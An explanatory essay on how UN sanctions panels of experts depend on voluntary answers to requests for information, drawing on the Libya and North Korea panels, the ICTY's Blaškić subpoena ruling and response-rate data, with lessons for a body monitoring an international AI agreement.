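# How UN sanctions panels depend on voluntary answers from companies, banks and registries, and what binding information duties would give an AI monitoring body

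## What a UN sanctions panel is and why it can only ask

A UN panel of experts is a small team of independent specialists whom the UN Secretary-General appoints to find out whether governments, companies and individuals are obeying Security Council sanctions. Some of these teams are called monitoring groups or monitoring teams. Their members travel to the regions concerned, interview suspected violators, search public databases and send letters, known as requests for information, asking governments, companies and other bodies for facts or documents. No UN rule obliges a company to answer these letters, and many go unanswered. A body monitoring an international agreement on artificial intelligence would face the same difficulty, because private firms would hold most of the relevant facts, such as who bought the chips and who rents the data centre. It would need either the firms' goodwill or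 a legal right to the answers.

### The Council, its committees and their experts

The UN Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and each can veto substantive decisions. Ten other countries serve two-year terms. The Council can impose sanctions to put pressure on a government or an armed group without using force. Its sanctions on the Democratic Republic of the Congo combine an arms embargo on armed groups with a travel ban and an asset freeze on listed people and organisations, as Xinhua reported in *UN Security Council renews DRC sanctions regime* (2026).

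Each sanctions regime has its own committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit. In June 2024 there were fourteen such committees, and nine panels or similar teams served ten of them (Kapoor 2024, *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*). The committees consist of diplomats, who decide by consensus. They do not always have the expertise that the subject demands (Ricart 2008, *Due Process of Law in the Fact-Finding Work*), so the panel supplies it.

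The Council normally asks the Secretary-General to set up a panel. UN staff then look for candidates, interview them and send a list to the committee, where any member can block a name without giving a reason. One of Kapoor's interviewees said that objections usually come from a permanent member. The experts work as consultants, mostly on contracts of a year or less, and may not take instructions from any government. Panels are small, with up to seven experts for North Korea under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1874 (2009)* and ten on the Angola panel ten years earlier.

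A panel expires unless the Council renews it, usually for a year at a time. On 30 November 2026 all fifteen members voted to extend the panel on the Somali armed group al-Shabaab until the end of 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee* (2026). The panel on Iran was revived in 2025 along with UN sanctions that Russia and China regard as having lapsed, and for a year the Council could not agree on whom to appoint, according to UNN's *Russia and China ended the UN mandate for independent monitoring*, which relays Reuters. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) cites diplomats who said the two countries had turned down eight proposed experts. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the panel's renewal.

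A panel usually delivers a midterm report, a final report and recommendations, and sometimes suggests names for the committee to add to a sanctions list. The Council wants the Congo group's next midterm report by 30 December 2026 and its final report by 15 June 2027. The committee or the Council decides what happens next, and often takes no action. Still, a report can have large effects. After the Congo group accused Rwanda in 2012 of breaking an arms embargo, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and others suspended aid to Rwanda. Kapoor also cites criminal cases in which national authorities drew on panel findings.

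### Where the legal chain stops

UN sanctions are binding because of two articles of the UN Charter. Under Article 25, Member States agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Article 41 lets the Council choose measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade or transport links, and have Member States apply them. A decision under Article 41 therefore binds governments, and it reaches companies only through national law.

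In paragraph 17 of Resolution 1874, for example, the Council decided that Member States must forbid their nationals, and anyone on their territory, to refuel or service a North Korean ship if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it carried banned cargo. A fuel supplier that refuels such a ship commits an offence if the state whose law governs the supplier has passed the necessary law. If that state has not, it is in breach of its duty to the UN, but in most legal systems a court could not punish the supplier. The Council also appealed directly to private business once in the resolution, calling upon "international financial and credit institutions" to make no new loans to North Korea except for humanitarian and development purposes, but it attached no penalty.

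The panel is outside this chain. Article 29 of the Charter allows the Council to create whatever subsidiary bodies it needs, and a panel is one of them, reporting to the committee and the Council. It has no judicial powers and cannot issue a subpoena, an order backed by a penalty. It can send a company a letter, signed by the panel's coordinator and sent by the UN Secretariat, but the company has no more legal duty to answer it than to answer a journalist. A company that stays silent risks criticism in a public report or, if the panel finds enough against it, a proposal to put it on the sanctions list, to which every member of the committee would have to agree. The experts' immunity from arrest and the inviolability of their papers protect them from interference but give them no right to see anyone else's papers.

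The remaining route is through the company's home state. A government can often use customs inspectors, bank supervisors or courts, which a panel lacks, to get a sales ledger or bank record from a company. Whether it must do so for a panel depends on what the Council has told governments about panels, and particularly on the verb the Council chose.

### Urges, requests, decides

When the Council "decides" that states "shall" do something, Article 25 obliges them to do it. "Requires" is also binding. Under Resolution 1874, for example, a government that seized North Korean cargo had to report the seizure to the sanctions committee. The Council mostly uses "requests" for the Secretary-General, who carries out its instructions as part of his job. When the Council uses the word for a state, it is by itself an invitation. Lawyers argue over "calls upon", whose force varies with the text around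 it. "Urges" plainly creates no obligation, though a government that ignores it may look bad.

In Resolution 1874 the Council "urges" governments, UN agencies and others to give the North Korea panel their full cooperation, especially by sharing information they already have. Companies are included only as "other interested parties". The Secretariat uses the same verb on the UN's web page for the North Korea committee and adds that states "are encouraged to respond promptly and thoroughly" to requests for information. The language has not become stronger since. When the Council extended the Congo group's mandate in June 2026, it called for enhanced cooperation between all states and the experts, according to Xinhua's summary of Resolution 2825.

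The Council did impose binding duties elsewhere in Resolution 1874. Thirteen paragraphs before the clause on the panel, it decided that all states "shall cooperate" in seizing and disposing of banned cargo. Earlier still, it decided that North Korea must give the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, whatever access to people, documents, equipment and facilities the agency judged necessary. The drafters therefore had the wording for a binding information duty and used it for the agency, but only urged cooperation with the panel.

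A court has rejected the argument that a mandate to gather information obliges others to provide it, though the case concerned a different body. The same argument could be made about the panel, whose mandate was to "gather, examine and analyze information" from states and other interested parties.

### The tribunal that could give orders

In 1993 the Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) to try people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. The tribunal had no police, so the Council put a duty to cooperate into Article 29 of the tribunal's statute (unrelated to Article 29 of the Charter). States had to comply with the tribunal's requests, as well as its orders, to locate people, take testimony, produce evidence, serve documents, and arrest and hand over suspects.

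The case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, tested the limits of this power. In January 1997 Judge Gabrielle Kirk McDonald issued a subpoena for documents to Croatia and its defence minister, Gojko Šušak. Croatia answered that no international court could subpoena a sovereign state. The ICTY's Appeals Chamber settled the matter on 29 October in its *Judgement on the Request of the Republic of Croatia for Review* (1997).

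The judges allowed binding orders against states but not subpoenas. The orders were binding because the Council had imposed the duty to cooperate under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace, and Article 25 requires members to carry out the Council's decisions. The duty fell on every UN member, including countries that had no part in the war. But the tribunal could not punish a state that refused. The judges could only make a formal finding that it had broken its obligation and report this to the Council, which could choose whether to act. The tribunal's president had reported non-compliance five times by then, and the Council had normally replied with a statement addressed to the offender. The Institute for War and Peace Reporting's *The Appeals Chamber 'Subpoena Decision'* (1997) pointed out this oddity, arguing that a binding order ought to have some penalty behind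 it, yet the power to impose one lay with others.

Private individuals were in a much weaker position than states. The judges held that the tribunal could subpoena them, and could punish those who disobeyed for contempt, if need be in their absence. Normally the order would go through the national authorities, whose own penalties were likely to work faster. The tribunal could go straight to the person where national law allowed it, or where the government was obstructing the case. Government officials acting as officials fell outside all this. The judges treated them as instruments of their state, so that any order had to go to the state itself, and the subpoena to Šušak could not stand. (It was here that the Chamber dealt with the argument from mandate to duty. The prosecutor had a statutory power to seek help from officials, and it would be "fallacious", the judges wrote, to infer that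 the officials were therefore obliged to give it.)

The judges said that a state's duty to cooperate covered documents in the government's own hands and also steps against people under its jurisdiction, such as compelling them to surrender evidence under threat of a national penalty. The sanctions system lacks this duty. If the Council had written a similar clause for a panel, the panel could have demanded an arms manufacturer's sales ledger from the manufacturer's home state, and the state would have had to get it. It is harder to say whether the panel could have demanded the ledger from the manufacturer directly, because the judges were ruling on individuals and had no company before them.

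The tribunal's order to a state had to identify specific documents, explain why they mattered to the trial, allow reasonable time and avoid undue burdens. A party could not demand hundreds of documents at once. The judges rejected Croatia's claim that it could withhold documents on national security grounds, but they allowed a state with real secrets to show them to a single judge in private. They also advised prosecutors and defence lawyers to request documents first and seek an order only if the state declined.

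Such a clause would help a panel only modestly against a government determined to refuse, because the last resort would still be a report to the Council, which panels already write. The government's silence would, however, become a breach of law, and by the judges' reasoning every other UN member would have a legal interest in demanding that the breach end. The clause would help more with governments that are willing to help but have no legal ground for forcing a company to open its books, and with companies that would answer if silence had consequences.

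### Why the Council gave panels less

The tribunal was already operating when the Council began sending expert teams to monitor sanctions, so the Council knew of the stronger model when it gave those teams weaker powers.

The UN Security Council created panels partly because its sanctions committees in New York had struggled to see whether anyone was obeying the sanctions they administered. In 1995 the Council set up a commission of inquiry into breaches of the arms embargo on Rwanda. In 1999 Robert Fowler, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the Angola committee, persuaded it to do something similar for the embargo on UNITA, an Angolan rebel movement. One aim was for independent experts to "name and shame" violators. The Angola panel had six months to collect information, investigate reports (with visits to the countries concerned), identify those who helped UNITA and recommend remedies.

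The panel's members went to up to thirty countries and talked to officials, police, intelligence sources, trade associations, companies and journalists. They relied heavily on videotaped interviews with UNITA defectors. In March 2000 the panel publicly named the serving presidents of Burkina Faso and Togo. Kapoor reports one commentator's view that it became the blueprint for later panels. If so, they inherited a design built on travel, persuasion and publicity. In 2006 a working group of Council members described panels as "non-judiciary" bodies. According to *United Nations expert panels* (Clément, 2025), a second phase in their development came with the understanding that they needed genuine investigative powers, but they did not receive the power to compel answers.

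There is less evidence about why the Council did not give the panels the power to compel answers. In her history of the panels' origins, Kapoor explains why the Council wanted independent monitors but leaves this question open. What follows is inference.

One likely reason is that a panel can still report with gaps in its evidence, but such gaps often cause a trial to fail. The Appeals Chamber derived the tribunal's power over individuals from the purpose of its statute, which was to try people for grave crimes, and it called the power to give orders to states "novel and indeed unique". By that standard, the panels' inability to compel answers is normal for an international body, and the tribunal is the exception.

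Fairness is another argument against giving panels subpoena power. Ricart argued that panels already did quasi-judicial work, with serious consequences for the people and firms they named, but without the procedural protections that should come with it. The tribunal had judges to decide whether a demand for documents was relevant, specific and not too burdensome. A panel of five or ten consultants has no one to do this, so a subpoena power would have made Ricart's objection far stronger. Some experts also did not want panels to become more like courts. Several of those surveyed for a 2015 review of UN sanctions feared that even standard working methods would reduce their flexibility and independence.

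Politics may also explain why panels can only ask. After the Angola report, African and European governments attacked its methods in the Council. The Council welcomed the report, but the five-member body it set up to continue the work included none of the original experts. Permanent members have since tried to hold up reports that accused them or their partners. This fits the view that Council members would not have given a panel the power to compel answers from their own ministries and companies. But it shows how governments treated panels once they existed, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they thought when they drafted the mandates. The same five permanent members had also accepted a duty to cooperate with the Yugoslavia tribunal, and that duty applied to them too.

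They may have felt fairly safe accepting it. The prosecutor herself told the Appeals Chamber that the tribunal would rarely, if ever, need its compulsory powers against countries outside the former Yugoslavia, and the judges agreed that the former belligerents were the more likely targets. A sanctions panel, by contrast, sends letters wherever the goods, ships and money have gone, which can easily include the territory of a permanent member.

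## How a request for information travels and how often it is answered

In 2021 the North Korea panel wrote to eleven foreign universities to find out whether any of them was passing on knowledge useful to the country's weapons programmes. Kim Chaek University of Technology, in Pyongyang, had identified them as its "international friendship" universities. The University of Trieste, in Italy, replied directly. The Russian government replied for the Pacific National University, and the Chinese government replied about its universities' dealings in general. The panel's midterm report, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (UN Panel of Experts, 2021), summarised these answers and said that the investigations were continuing.

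A letter like these has to get through several stages before it contributes to a finding, and it can fail at any of them.

### Finding someone to ask

A panel can only ask about something it already partly knows. Here the panel had used reports by scientific institutes to find a separate set of eleven papers that North Korean institutions and Chinese universities published together in 2019. It was worried about composite structures and vibration analysis, two fields that have ordinary industrial uses but are also needed to design nuclear equipment and ballistic missiles. A Security Council resolution of 2016 restricts scientific cooperation with North Korea. The panel got names and subjects from the papers, and addresses from Kim Chaek's list of friends. If a university had worked with North Korean scientists without publishing anything, and Kim Chaek had not advertised the link, the panel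 would not have known to write to that university.

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors an arms embargo, an asset freeze and illicit oil exports, finds many of the recipients of its requests by watching ships and aircraft. Its *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1973* (2024) describes the method. A ship attracts attention if it switches off its tracking signal, keeps changing its name or owner, or carries containers along the edge of its deck that hide the rest of the cargo. For aircraft, the signs include a burst of unscheduled flights on a little-used route and unloading at night. The panel wants several such signs before it reports a violation.

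The panel can then ask an airline for specific documents, such as the flight plan, technical logbook, journey log and weight and balance report. Naming the documents lets an honest operator know exactly what to send. It also makes evasion easier to spot, because an airline that has flown a cargo plane to Libya ought to have these papers. Some airlines that answer send cargo manifests with invented consignees or a customs value of zero.

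Sometimes the panel chooses not to write to a person it may propose for sanctions. Its rules say the person should normally get an "opportunity to reply" to the allegations, but the panel may withhold this if a warning would endanger its sources or members, harm humanitarian work, cut off its access to essential sources, or let the person move assets.

### Writing to the company or through its government

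The panel next has to decide whether to write to the company directly or to the government. If it writes to the company, only the company has to act. A letter to the government goes through the country's permanent mission, its embassy to the UN in New York. The mission passes it to the foreign ministry, which passes it to the department that deals with the subject, and that department may or may not approach the company. This route is longer, but the department may have the power to demand the documents.

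It also lets a government do nothing. At a workshop in 2016, former members of the Iran panel said that governments had failed to act on their requests for access to companies, and that leaks had closed informal channels. Leaks matter because much of what a panel learns comes from people who talk in confidence. A customs officer or export manager who thinks his words may reach a newspaper or the government under investigation has good reason to stop talking.

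The university replies show how the route affects the answer. Trieste told the panel that it had no formal relationship with Kim Chaek. Russia said the same about the Pacific National University, but added that it had identified no violation, which is a government's legal verdict on an institution in its own country. When the panel asked China to clarify the nature of the joint papers, China also gave a legal verdict and did not say what the scientists were doing together. It replied that there were "no prohibited academic exchanges, scientific cooperation or joint studies" between its universities and North Korea. It added that no resolution forbade the friendships between universities and that they met a need for cultural and educational exchange.

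Even the direct answer from Trieste was incomplete. Two professors can write papers together for years without any formal relationship between their universities, and that kind of contact had prompted the enquiry.

The Libya panel has a rule that addresses this problem. When it offers someone the opportunity to reply, it deals with that person directly except in exceptional circumstances. The person may choose to answer through a lawyer or a government, but no third party may decide, without the person's knowledge, to what extent he or she deals with the panel. If the same principle applied to universities and companies, a government could still answer for them, but only with their knowledge. However, a panel usually cannot tell whether a mission has passed its letter on.

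### The deadline and the reminder

The last letters counted in the UN Libya panel's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) were sent by 18 January 2021 and asked for replies before 15 February, so recipients had up to four weeks. For its 2024 report, the panel counted letters with a deadline of 24 October or earlier and allowed one more week for late replies. If a recipient misses the deadline, the panel can send a reminder and wait again.

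*التقرير النهائي لفريق الخبراء المنشأ عملا بالقرار 1973 (2011) بشأن ليبيا* (2026), the final report of the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, records one 2025 request from beginning to end. On 4 April the panel asked the Libyan authorities for visas, a request they could answer without searching an archive. The panel got no reply and asked again on 22 August, 140 days later. On 7 October the authorities granted visas valid for three months. The experts arrived on 16 November, more than seven months after the first request, and met 24 Libyan bodies in Tripoli and Benghazi before leaving on 26 November. The panel had to deliver its report to the sanctions committee on 19 February.

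When a panel has a one-year mandate, a government can stall an enquiry without refusing it. A reply that takes six months may come too late for the panel to send a second letter, and panels often reach the main question only in that second letter, after reading the first answer.

Sometimes a panel has no one left to remind. In 2020 the Libya panel had a contact in the forces of Khalifa Haftar, the commander who controls eastern Libya. The contact joined a videoconference on 8 May but answered none of the panel's letters. On 20 July he told the panel that a liaison committee was replacing him. The panel received no contact details for the committee and failed to reach Haftar's officials by other means.

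### From the reply to the report

A reply may contain very little information. In 2024 the Libya panel was investigating the General Electric Company of Libya, the state power company, which it had identified as the main source of the surplus diesel that armed groups were smuggling abroad. It found that the company's chairman took instructions from Abdelghani Al-Kikli, who commanded one of the strongest armed groups in Tripoli. On 30 September the panel invited Al-Kikli to reply. He answered through a representative on WhatsApp that the claims were unfounded, that an international firm audited the company's accounts and that he had no part in running it, and he enclosed a list of auditing firms. The panel judged that the answer lacked detail and credibility. It had grounds to doubt him, because the Libyan Audit Bureau, the state's own auditor, had been unable to audit the company in 2022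 or 2023 when the armed men guarding its headquarters would not let the auditors in. The company never answered the one letter the panel sent it.

In February 2024 Haftar's forces gave the panel an eight-volume, 556-page response to its previous annual report. They had ignored the panel's letters four years earlier. The published findings seem to have given them a reason to reply, although the tables below suggest that relations had also improved more generally.

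The panel has to fit the replies it receives into a report with a UN word limit, so it puts the details in annexes. The UN circulates most annexes unedited and only in the language in which the panel wrote them. The panel hands the report to the sanctions committee, whose members discuss it before it goes to the Council. The Libya panel's 2021 report reached the committee on 18 February and the Council on 8 March. Experts can have their disagreement with colleagues recorded. In the 2021 North Korea report, two experts stated in a footnote that the nature and technology of the projectiles North Korea launched that March were unclear.

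The Libya panel's method allows it to consider reporting to the committee any party that fails to supply information on breaches of human rights and the laws of war. For aircraft, the panel treats an operator's missing or inaccurate answers as one sign of covert or illicit activity.

### How often anyone answers

The North Korea panel wrote in the summary of its 2021 midterm report that more than half of its requests for information were unanswered and that Member States' engagement with it was "patchy". The summary does not give the number of requests or separate companies from governments, so it is unclear from the summary which were the greater obstacle.

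The Libya panel kept better records. An annex to its reports lists every government, organisation and company it wrote to, with the number of letters sent, replies received and replies still awaited. The annex leaves out requests for visas and visits, so the seven-month wait of 2025 would not lower anyone's response rate. The response rates below are the replies divided by the letters.

| Period | Recipients | Letters | Replies | Response rate |
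|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 to February 2020 | Governments | 91 | 55 | 60% |
| October 2019 to February 2020 | Companies | 36 | 21 | 58% |
| February 2020 to February 2021 | Governments | 205 | 117 | 57% |
| February 2020 to February 2021 | Companies | 116 | 62 | 53% |
| July to November 2023 | Governments | 22 | 11 | 50% |
| July to November 2023 | Companies | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| November 2023 to October 2024 | Governments | 126 | 50 | 40% |
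| November 2023 to October 2024 | Companies | 43 | 24 | 56% |

The figure of 117 replies includes a correction that the UN Panel of Experts on Libya issued in May 2021. The panel had first counted 116 because it had recorded no answer to its one letter to Italy in that period. The rows in the annex's 2021 tables also add up to slightly fewer letters and replies than the totals printed beneath them, but using the rows would change the combined reply rates for governments and for companies by less than half a percentage point each.

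Across both periods in each report, governments answered 172 of 296 letters (55 + 117 out of 91 + 205), or 58 per cent, in the 2021 report and 61 of 148, or 41 per cent, in the 2024 report. Companies answered 83 of 152, or 55 per cent, in the 2021 report and 24 of 45, or 53 per cent, in the 2024 report. The government response rate fell from slightly above the company rate to clearly below it. Including a small number of letters to armed groups and regional organisations, 54 per cent of the letters in the 2024 report went unanswered, in line with what the North Korea panel reported for 2021.

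In the 2021 report, 27 of the 152 letters to companies went to a single law firm, Holman Fenwick Willan, which sent 23 replies. Without it, the response rate for companies drops to 48 per cent (60 of 125). In the 2024 report, the heading of the main company table gives a period ending in May, but the table's notes run to the end of October, so the count may not cover the same months as the count for governments.

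Counting companies instead of letters gives much the same result. In the longer of the two periods in the 2021 report, the panel wrote to 70 companies, and 31 never replied. In the longer period of the 2024 report, it wrote to 36, and 18 never replied. The panel seems to have seldom written to a silent company twice. The reports list only one letter to each of the 18 silent companies in 2024 and to 24 of the 31 in 2021, though the panel may have left reminders out of the count. If it did not, writing again would have been a fairly easy improvement, although the other seven silent companies in 2021 each received two or three letters and answered none.

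The fall among governments is harder to explain. Libya did not cause it, because although it received more letters than any other country in both reports, its response rate rose from 6 of 36 to 13 of 29. The other governments answered 64 per cent of their letters (166 of 260) in the earlier figures and 40 per cent (48 of 119) in the later ones. In the longer period of the 2024 report, 22 of the 45 governments that received letters answered none. These included Canada, Ireland, Norway and Sweden, which received one letter each, so poverty, disorder and hostility to the sanctions do not explain every case.

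Among the Council's permanent members, Russia and China answered a larger share of their letters in the 2024 report than in the 2021 report, while the United States and France answered a smaller share. Russia went from four of ten to five of five, and China from none of one to one of one. The United States went from four of five to none of seven, and France from three of three to none of three. The United Kingdom answered nearly all of its letters in both. The numbers are too small to support much of a theory, but they show that Western governments do not always answer panels and that Russia and China sometimes do.

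These rates are a poor guide to what a panel learned. Some requests are listed as unanswered only because the reply came after the cut-off. Any letter back counts as a reply, so China's statement that its universities had done nothing prohibited would raise the response rate as much as a complete set of laboratory records. The tables therefore give only a rough upper limit on the share of letters that brought in useful information on time.

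Besides the answers about Kim Chaek's partners, the North Korea panel had heard from universities in Cuba, Indonesia, Syria and Viet Nam that Kim Il Sung University had described as "sister universities". They said their exchanges covered only law, language, tourism and education. Every reply in that part of the report denied or dismissed any wrongdoing. The replies may all have been true, but a university with something to admit had no reason to reply.

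### Why recipients stay silent

The tables list who did not answer but not why, so any account of motives is partly guesswork. Five explanations are plausible, and more than one may apply to the same letter.

The simplest explanation is that nobody has to answer. A busy official or company secretary will deal first with letters that carry a penalty for not replying. This explains a good deal of the silence from governments that had no evident quarrel with the panel, such as Norway's or Ireland's. It also fits the roughly equal response rates of companies and governments in 2021, since neither faced a penalty for staying silent.

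Legal risk can make silence the prudent choice even for a company that has done nothing wrong. Any documents it hands over may be used for a sanctions listing or a criminal case, and it may owe its customers confidentiality. Several addressees in the Libya panel's company tables are law firms, which suggests that their clients treated the letters as a legal matter. A lawyer will make sure that an answer contains no more than it has to, but lawyers do not always recommend silence. The law firm Holman Fenwick Willan answered 23 of 27 letters, the most replies of any addressee in the tables.

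The work of answering probably matters less for a single letter than for a long correspondence. An airline can find the logbook for one flight without much work, but a government that receives letter after letter about its shipping companies, ports and arms exporters has to find officials to chase each one. Türkiye answered 7 of the 19 letters recorded in the 2021 report and 6 of the 17 in the 2024 report, about a third each time. The letters also make work for the panel. Six experts signed the 2021 report, and their panel sent 465 letters over sixteen months, each of which somebody had to draft, log and follow up.

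A government that objects to a request may hold back the panel's letter, as the Iran panel's members complained, or tell the company not to reply, or send its own reply in terms that end the discussion. There is little evidence of this, because governments seldom admit to blocking an answer. When no reply comes, the panel cannot tell whether a ministry held back the letter or the company ignored it.

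Finally, some recipients have something to hide. Governments are a particular problem, because the one that must pass a panel's questions to a company is sometimes itself the suspect. In 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya called the violations by states that directly supported the warring parties "extensive" and "blatant", and reported that these states' control of the whole supply chain made breaches harder to detect. Its 2026 report found Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye in breach of the arms embargo (Lester 2026, *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report*). A panel that wants the records of a company in one of these countries may have to request them through a ministry that the records would incriminate.

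A company's silence is weak evidence that it broke sanctions, though the Libya panel treats silence as a sign of guilt to a limited extent with airlines. Companies in the Libya tables left about 46 in every 100 letters unanswered. Suppose that a panel writes to 100 companies, 10 of which have broken the sanctions, and that 46 don't reply. Even if all 10 guilty companies are among the 46, the other 36 are innocent, so a silent company has about a 22 per cent chance of being guilty, compared with 10 per cent before the panel wrote. At this response rate, silence can at most roughly double the probability of guilt, and it raises it by less if some guilty companies reply with a denial.

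A binding information duty would change this calculation. If the law led nine in ten of the innocent companies to answer, only 9 of them would be silent alongside the 10 guilty ones. A silent company would then be more likely than not to have broken the sanctions (10 in 19, or 53 per cent). This benefit does not depend on guilty companies telling the truth. But the calculation assumes that they stay silent, and some would prefer to lie, so a duty also needs a penalty for false answers and an independent record to check answers against.

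### Dependence on those who know

Aurel Niederberger, a scholar who has studied the panels, argues that investigators who seek information become dependent on those who hold it. This dependence has effects beyond a low response rate. A panel that needs a second visit, interview or batch of documents has to consider how the people who can grant it will react to what it does with the first.

The Libya panel's rules allow it to decline to put allegations to somebody if doing so would restrict its access to vital sources. The rule is reasonable, and the panel applies it only where there is credible evidence of that danger, but it means that a source can affect how the panel treats other people. The panel also uses its visits to repair relations. After Libyan authorities had responded to its previous report, it offered during its 2024 visits to explain its mandate, its methods and parts of its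 findings to them, and it noted better cooperation from the foreign ministry. Nothing suggests that it softened any finding in return, and the report that followed was harsh about the armed groups that dominate Libya's institutions. But investigators who could demand documents would depend less on their subjects' goodwill.

Panels depend less on voluntary answers when an activity leaves traces that nobody can withhold. The Libya panel identified 185 illicit exports of diesel from the old harbour in Benghazi between March 2022 and late 2024, an estimated 1.125 million tons, although the networks behind them had no reason to help. A tanker has to sail in the open, it sits lower in the water when full, and its tracking signal, or the lack of one, can reveal what it is doing. The 2024 report's checklist of suspicious signs is largely meant to help find out from ships and aircraft what their operators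 will not disclose.

The North Korea panel's work on nuclear sites shows the limits of this kind of evidence. For much of this work, the panel relied on governments with better satellites than its own sources, so it depended on Member States for observations as well as answers. It checked some of what they told it against commercial images. The panel suspected that a building at Kangson, near Pyongyang, was a secret uranium enrichment plant, and it saw vehicles come and go there throughout the reporting period. But it could not confirm this without getting inside or hearing from someone who knew what the building contained.

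## Manufacturers and commodity traders

A weapon's manufacturer often knows who bought it. In October 2019 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya identified a 120-millimetre mortar bomb held by Khalifa Haftar's forces as a product of the Serbian company Krusik. Krusik confirmed that it had supplied the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and in its 2021 report the panel held the UAE responsible for the transfer to Libya. In October 2020 the panel identified mortar bombs of the same calibre held by opposing forces loyal to the government in Tripoli. The panel had two production lot numbers and knew that the bombs came from Bulgaria, but it reported no buyer and named nobody as responsible.

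The panel might have blamed the UAE without Krusik's help, because it had plenty of other evidence of Emirati support for Haftar. Krusik's answer also covered only the bomb's journey from Serbia to the Emirates, and the panel inferred the rest from where the bomb turned up. Still, a one-line answer can be more useful than a very long one. Haftar's forces gave the UN Panel of Experts on Libya 3,089 files, totalling 307 gigabytes, for its 2023 report. The files contained no new evidence, and reviewing them used up the year's budget for translation and interpretation.

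### What a factory can look up

A serial number identifies a single weapon, and a lot number identifies a batch of ammunition. With either, a manufacturer can usually look up when it made the goods, when it sold them and to whom. For arms, it should also have the export licence, by which its government allowed the sale, and an end-user certificate, in which the buyer declares who will use the goods. If the manufacturer sold through a distributor, its records may show only the distributor.

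The date matters because the Council banned arms supplies to Libya in February 2011, and weapons already there did not breach the embargo. Libya had received Russian Shmel munitions, which spread a cloud of fuel and ignite it, in 2007. When the panel identified more of them in April 2020, it had to decide whether they were old stock, and concluded that they came from a new batch. Some rifle cartridges had clearly arrived after the ban. The panel recorded them in June 2020, in positions near Tarhunah that a Russian private military company had abandoned. A Russian factory had made the lot in November 2019, so the cartridges had reached Libya within about seven months.

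A manufacturer can say much less about what happened to its goods after it sold them. If the buyer passes them on, the buyer records the transaction, and the manufacturer learns of it only if the buyer asks for permission or somebody finds the goods. An AI chip maker that sells to a server builder or distributor has the same problem. Licensed production can leave the original company with even less information. One armoured vehicle that the panel found with Haftar's forces was an American company's design, but an Egyptian firm had built it under licence, so the American company may never have had a record of that vehicle. The panel held Egypt responsible.

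Ordinary commercial goods may leave no useful trail. In November 2019 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya identified a drone from the Chinese maker Mugin in Libya. It listed the drone among violations by unidentified suppliers and users, noting that it was commercially available. It made the same remark about an anti-drone gun from another Chinese company, Dahua, and named no supplier for that either. A shop that sells a camera drone has no reason to ask for an end-user certificate. By 2023 the panel reported that Libyan armed groups widely used consumer drones and all-terrain vehicles for military purposes. A year later it found that Haftar's forces had obtained ships through private companies and militarised them after the transfer. The original sellers' records could have been complete and accurate without showing anything suspicious.

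Components are even harder to trace, because a maker of engines or circuit boards may be several sales away from the finished weapon. The UN panel on Yemen concluded that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the capital, were getting critical weapons parts from companies in Europe and Asia. They bought through a network of intermediaries that hid the supply chain, according to Trends MENA. When the Council extended the panel's mandate to December 2026, it asked for a separate report on components with both civilian and military uses and on the chemicals needed to make weapons, according to the UN account of the meeting.

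### When a government answers for the maker

In November 2024, fighters allied with Sudan's government captured a Rapid Support Forces (RSF) supply convoy in North Darfur. The RSF is the paramilitary group that has been at war with the Sudanese army since April 2023. The fighters posted photos and videos of the cargo online, and a serial number was legible on the mortar rounds.

Bulgaria's permanent mission to the UN told the Sudan panel in a letter on 19 December that Bulgaria had shipped 81-millimetre rounds with the same serial number to the UAE military in 2019, so the panel did not have to ask the manufacturer. Reuters (2025), which saw the letter, reported the following April that the panel was investigating how the rounds had got from the UAE to the convoy.

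A government that licenses arms exports has its own record of each sale, so its answer can be as good as the manufacturer's. No more than two months after the seizure, Bulgaria gave the buyer, year and calibre and confirmed a match with the number in the pictures. This was far more useful than the legal verdict on Chinese universities that China gave the North Korea panel. Bulgaria may have found it easy to help because its record showed a sale to another country's armed forces, so the next question was for somebody else.

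The panel could conclude that ammunition sold to the Emirati military had ended up in an RSF convoy, but it did not yet know who had moved it, or when in the intervening five years. The UAE might have sent it to the RSF, given it to a third party, or lost it. The UAE was best placed to have a record of where it went next.

Other official answers have been narrower. The Libya panel's 2021 report describes a surveillance aircraft carrying a Swedish-made camera. Sweden's export control authority told the panel that the camera was a dual-use product, meaning one with civilian and military uses, and was subject to European export controls. This established the camera's legal status, but the aircraft's history mattered more. An American company sold the plane to an Austrian one in May 2019. The Austrian company sold it to a company in the UAE on about 24 June, and it flew to Libya the next day.

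Governments also pass on a company's account without checking it. The panel had earlier found that Deek Aviation, a UAE company, broke the embargo with two cargo planes that a Libyan air strike destroyed. In November 2020 a Member State told the panel that Deek had described the cargo to the state's authorities as humanitarian aid. The state sent no evidence, and the panel kept its finding.

A panel's requests sometimes never reach the people who could answer them. When members of the Libya panel met ministries in Tripoli during the period covered by the 2023 report, they learned that important letters sent through Libya's mission in New York had not reached the responsible authorities. These included some that the panel considered essential to carrying out the arms embargo.

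### Answers that end the trail

In September 2020 the Libya panel identified armoured vehicles with a roof mount for weapons that closely resembled the Tundra, a model made by a company in the UAE. The panel consulted the company, which denied that the vehicles were Tundras and offered no other explanation. The panel recorded the denial in its table and named nobody as responsible. The company may have been right, because armoured vehicles built on similar chassis often look alike. A chassis number might have settled the question, but the panel did not have one.

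An honest company can also lack the records a panel needs. The panel found an Antonov An-12 cargo plane flying for Haftar's forces in 2020 and traced it to a former user, Allied Services Limited of South Sudan. On 30 October the company replied that it had leased the plane from an Emirati owner, ALA International, in April 2015 and returned it that November, although the plane had stayed in storage in Juba, the South Sudanese capital.

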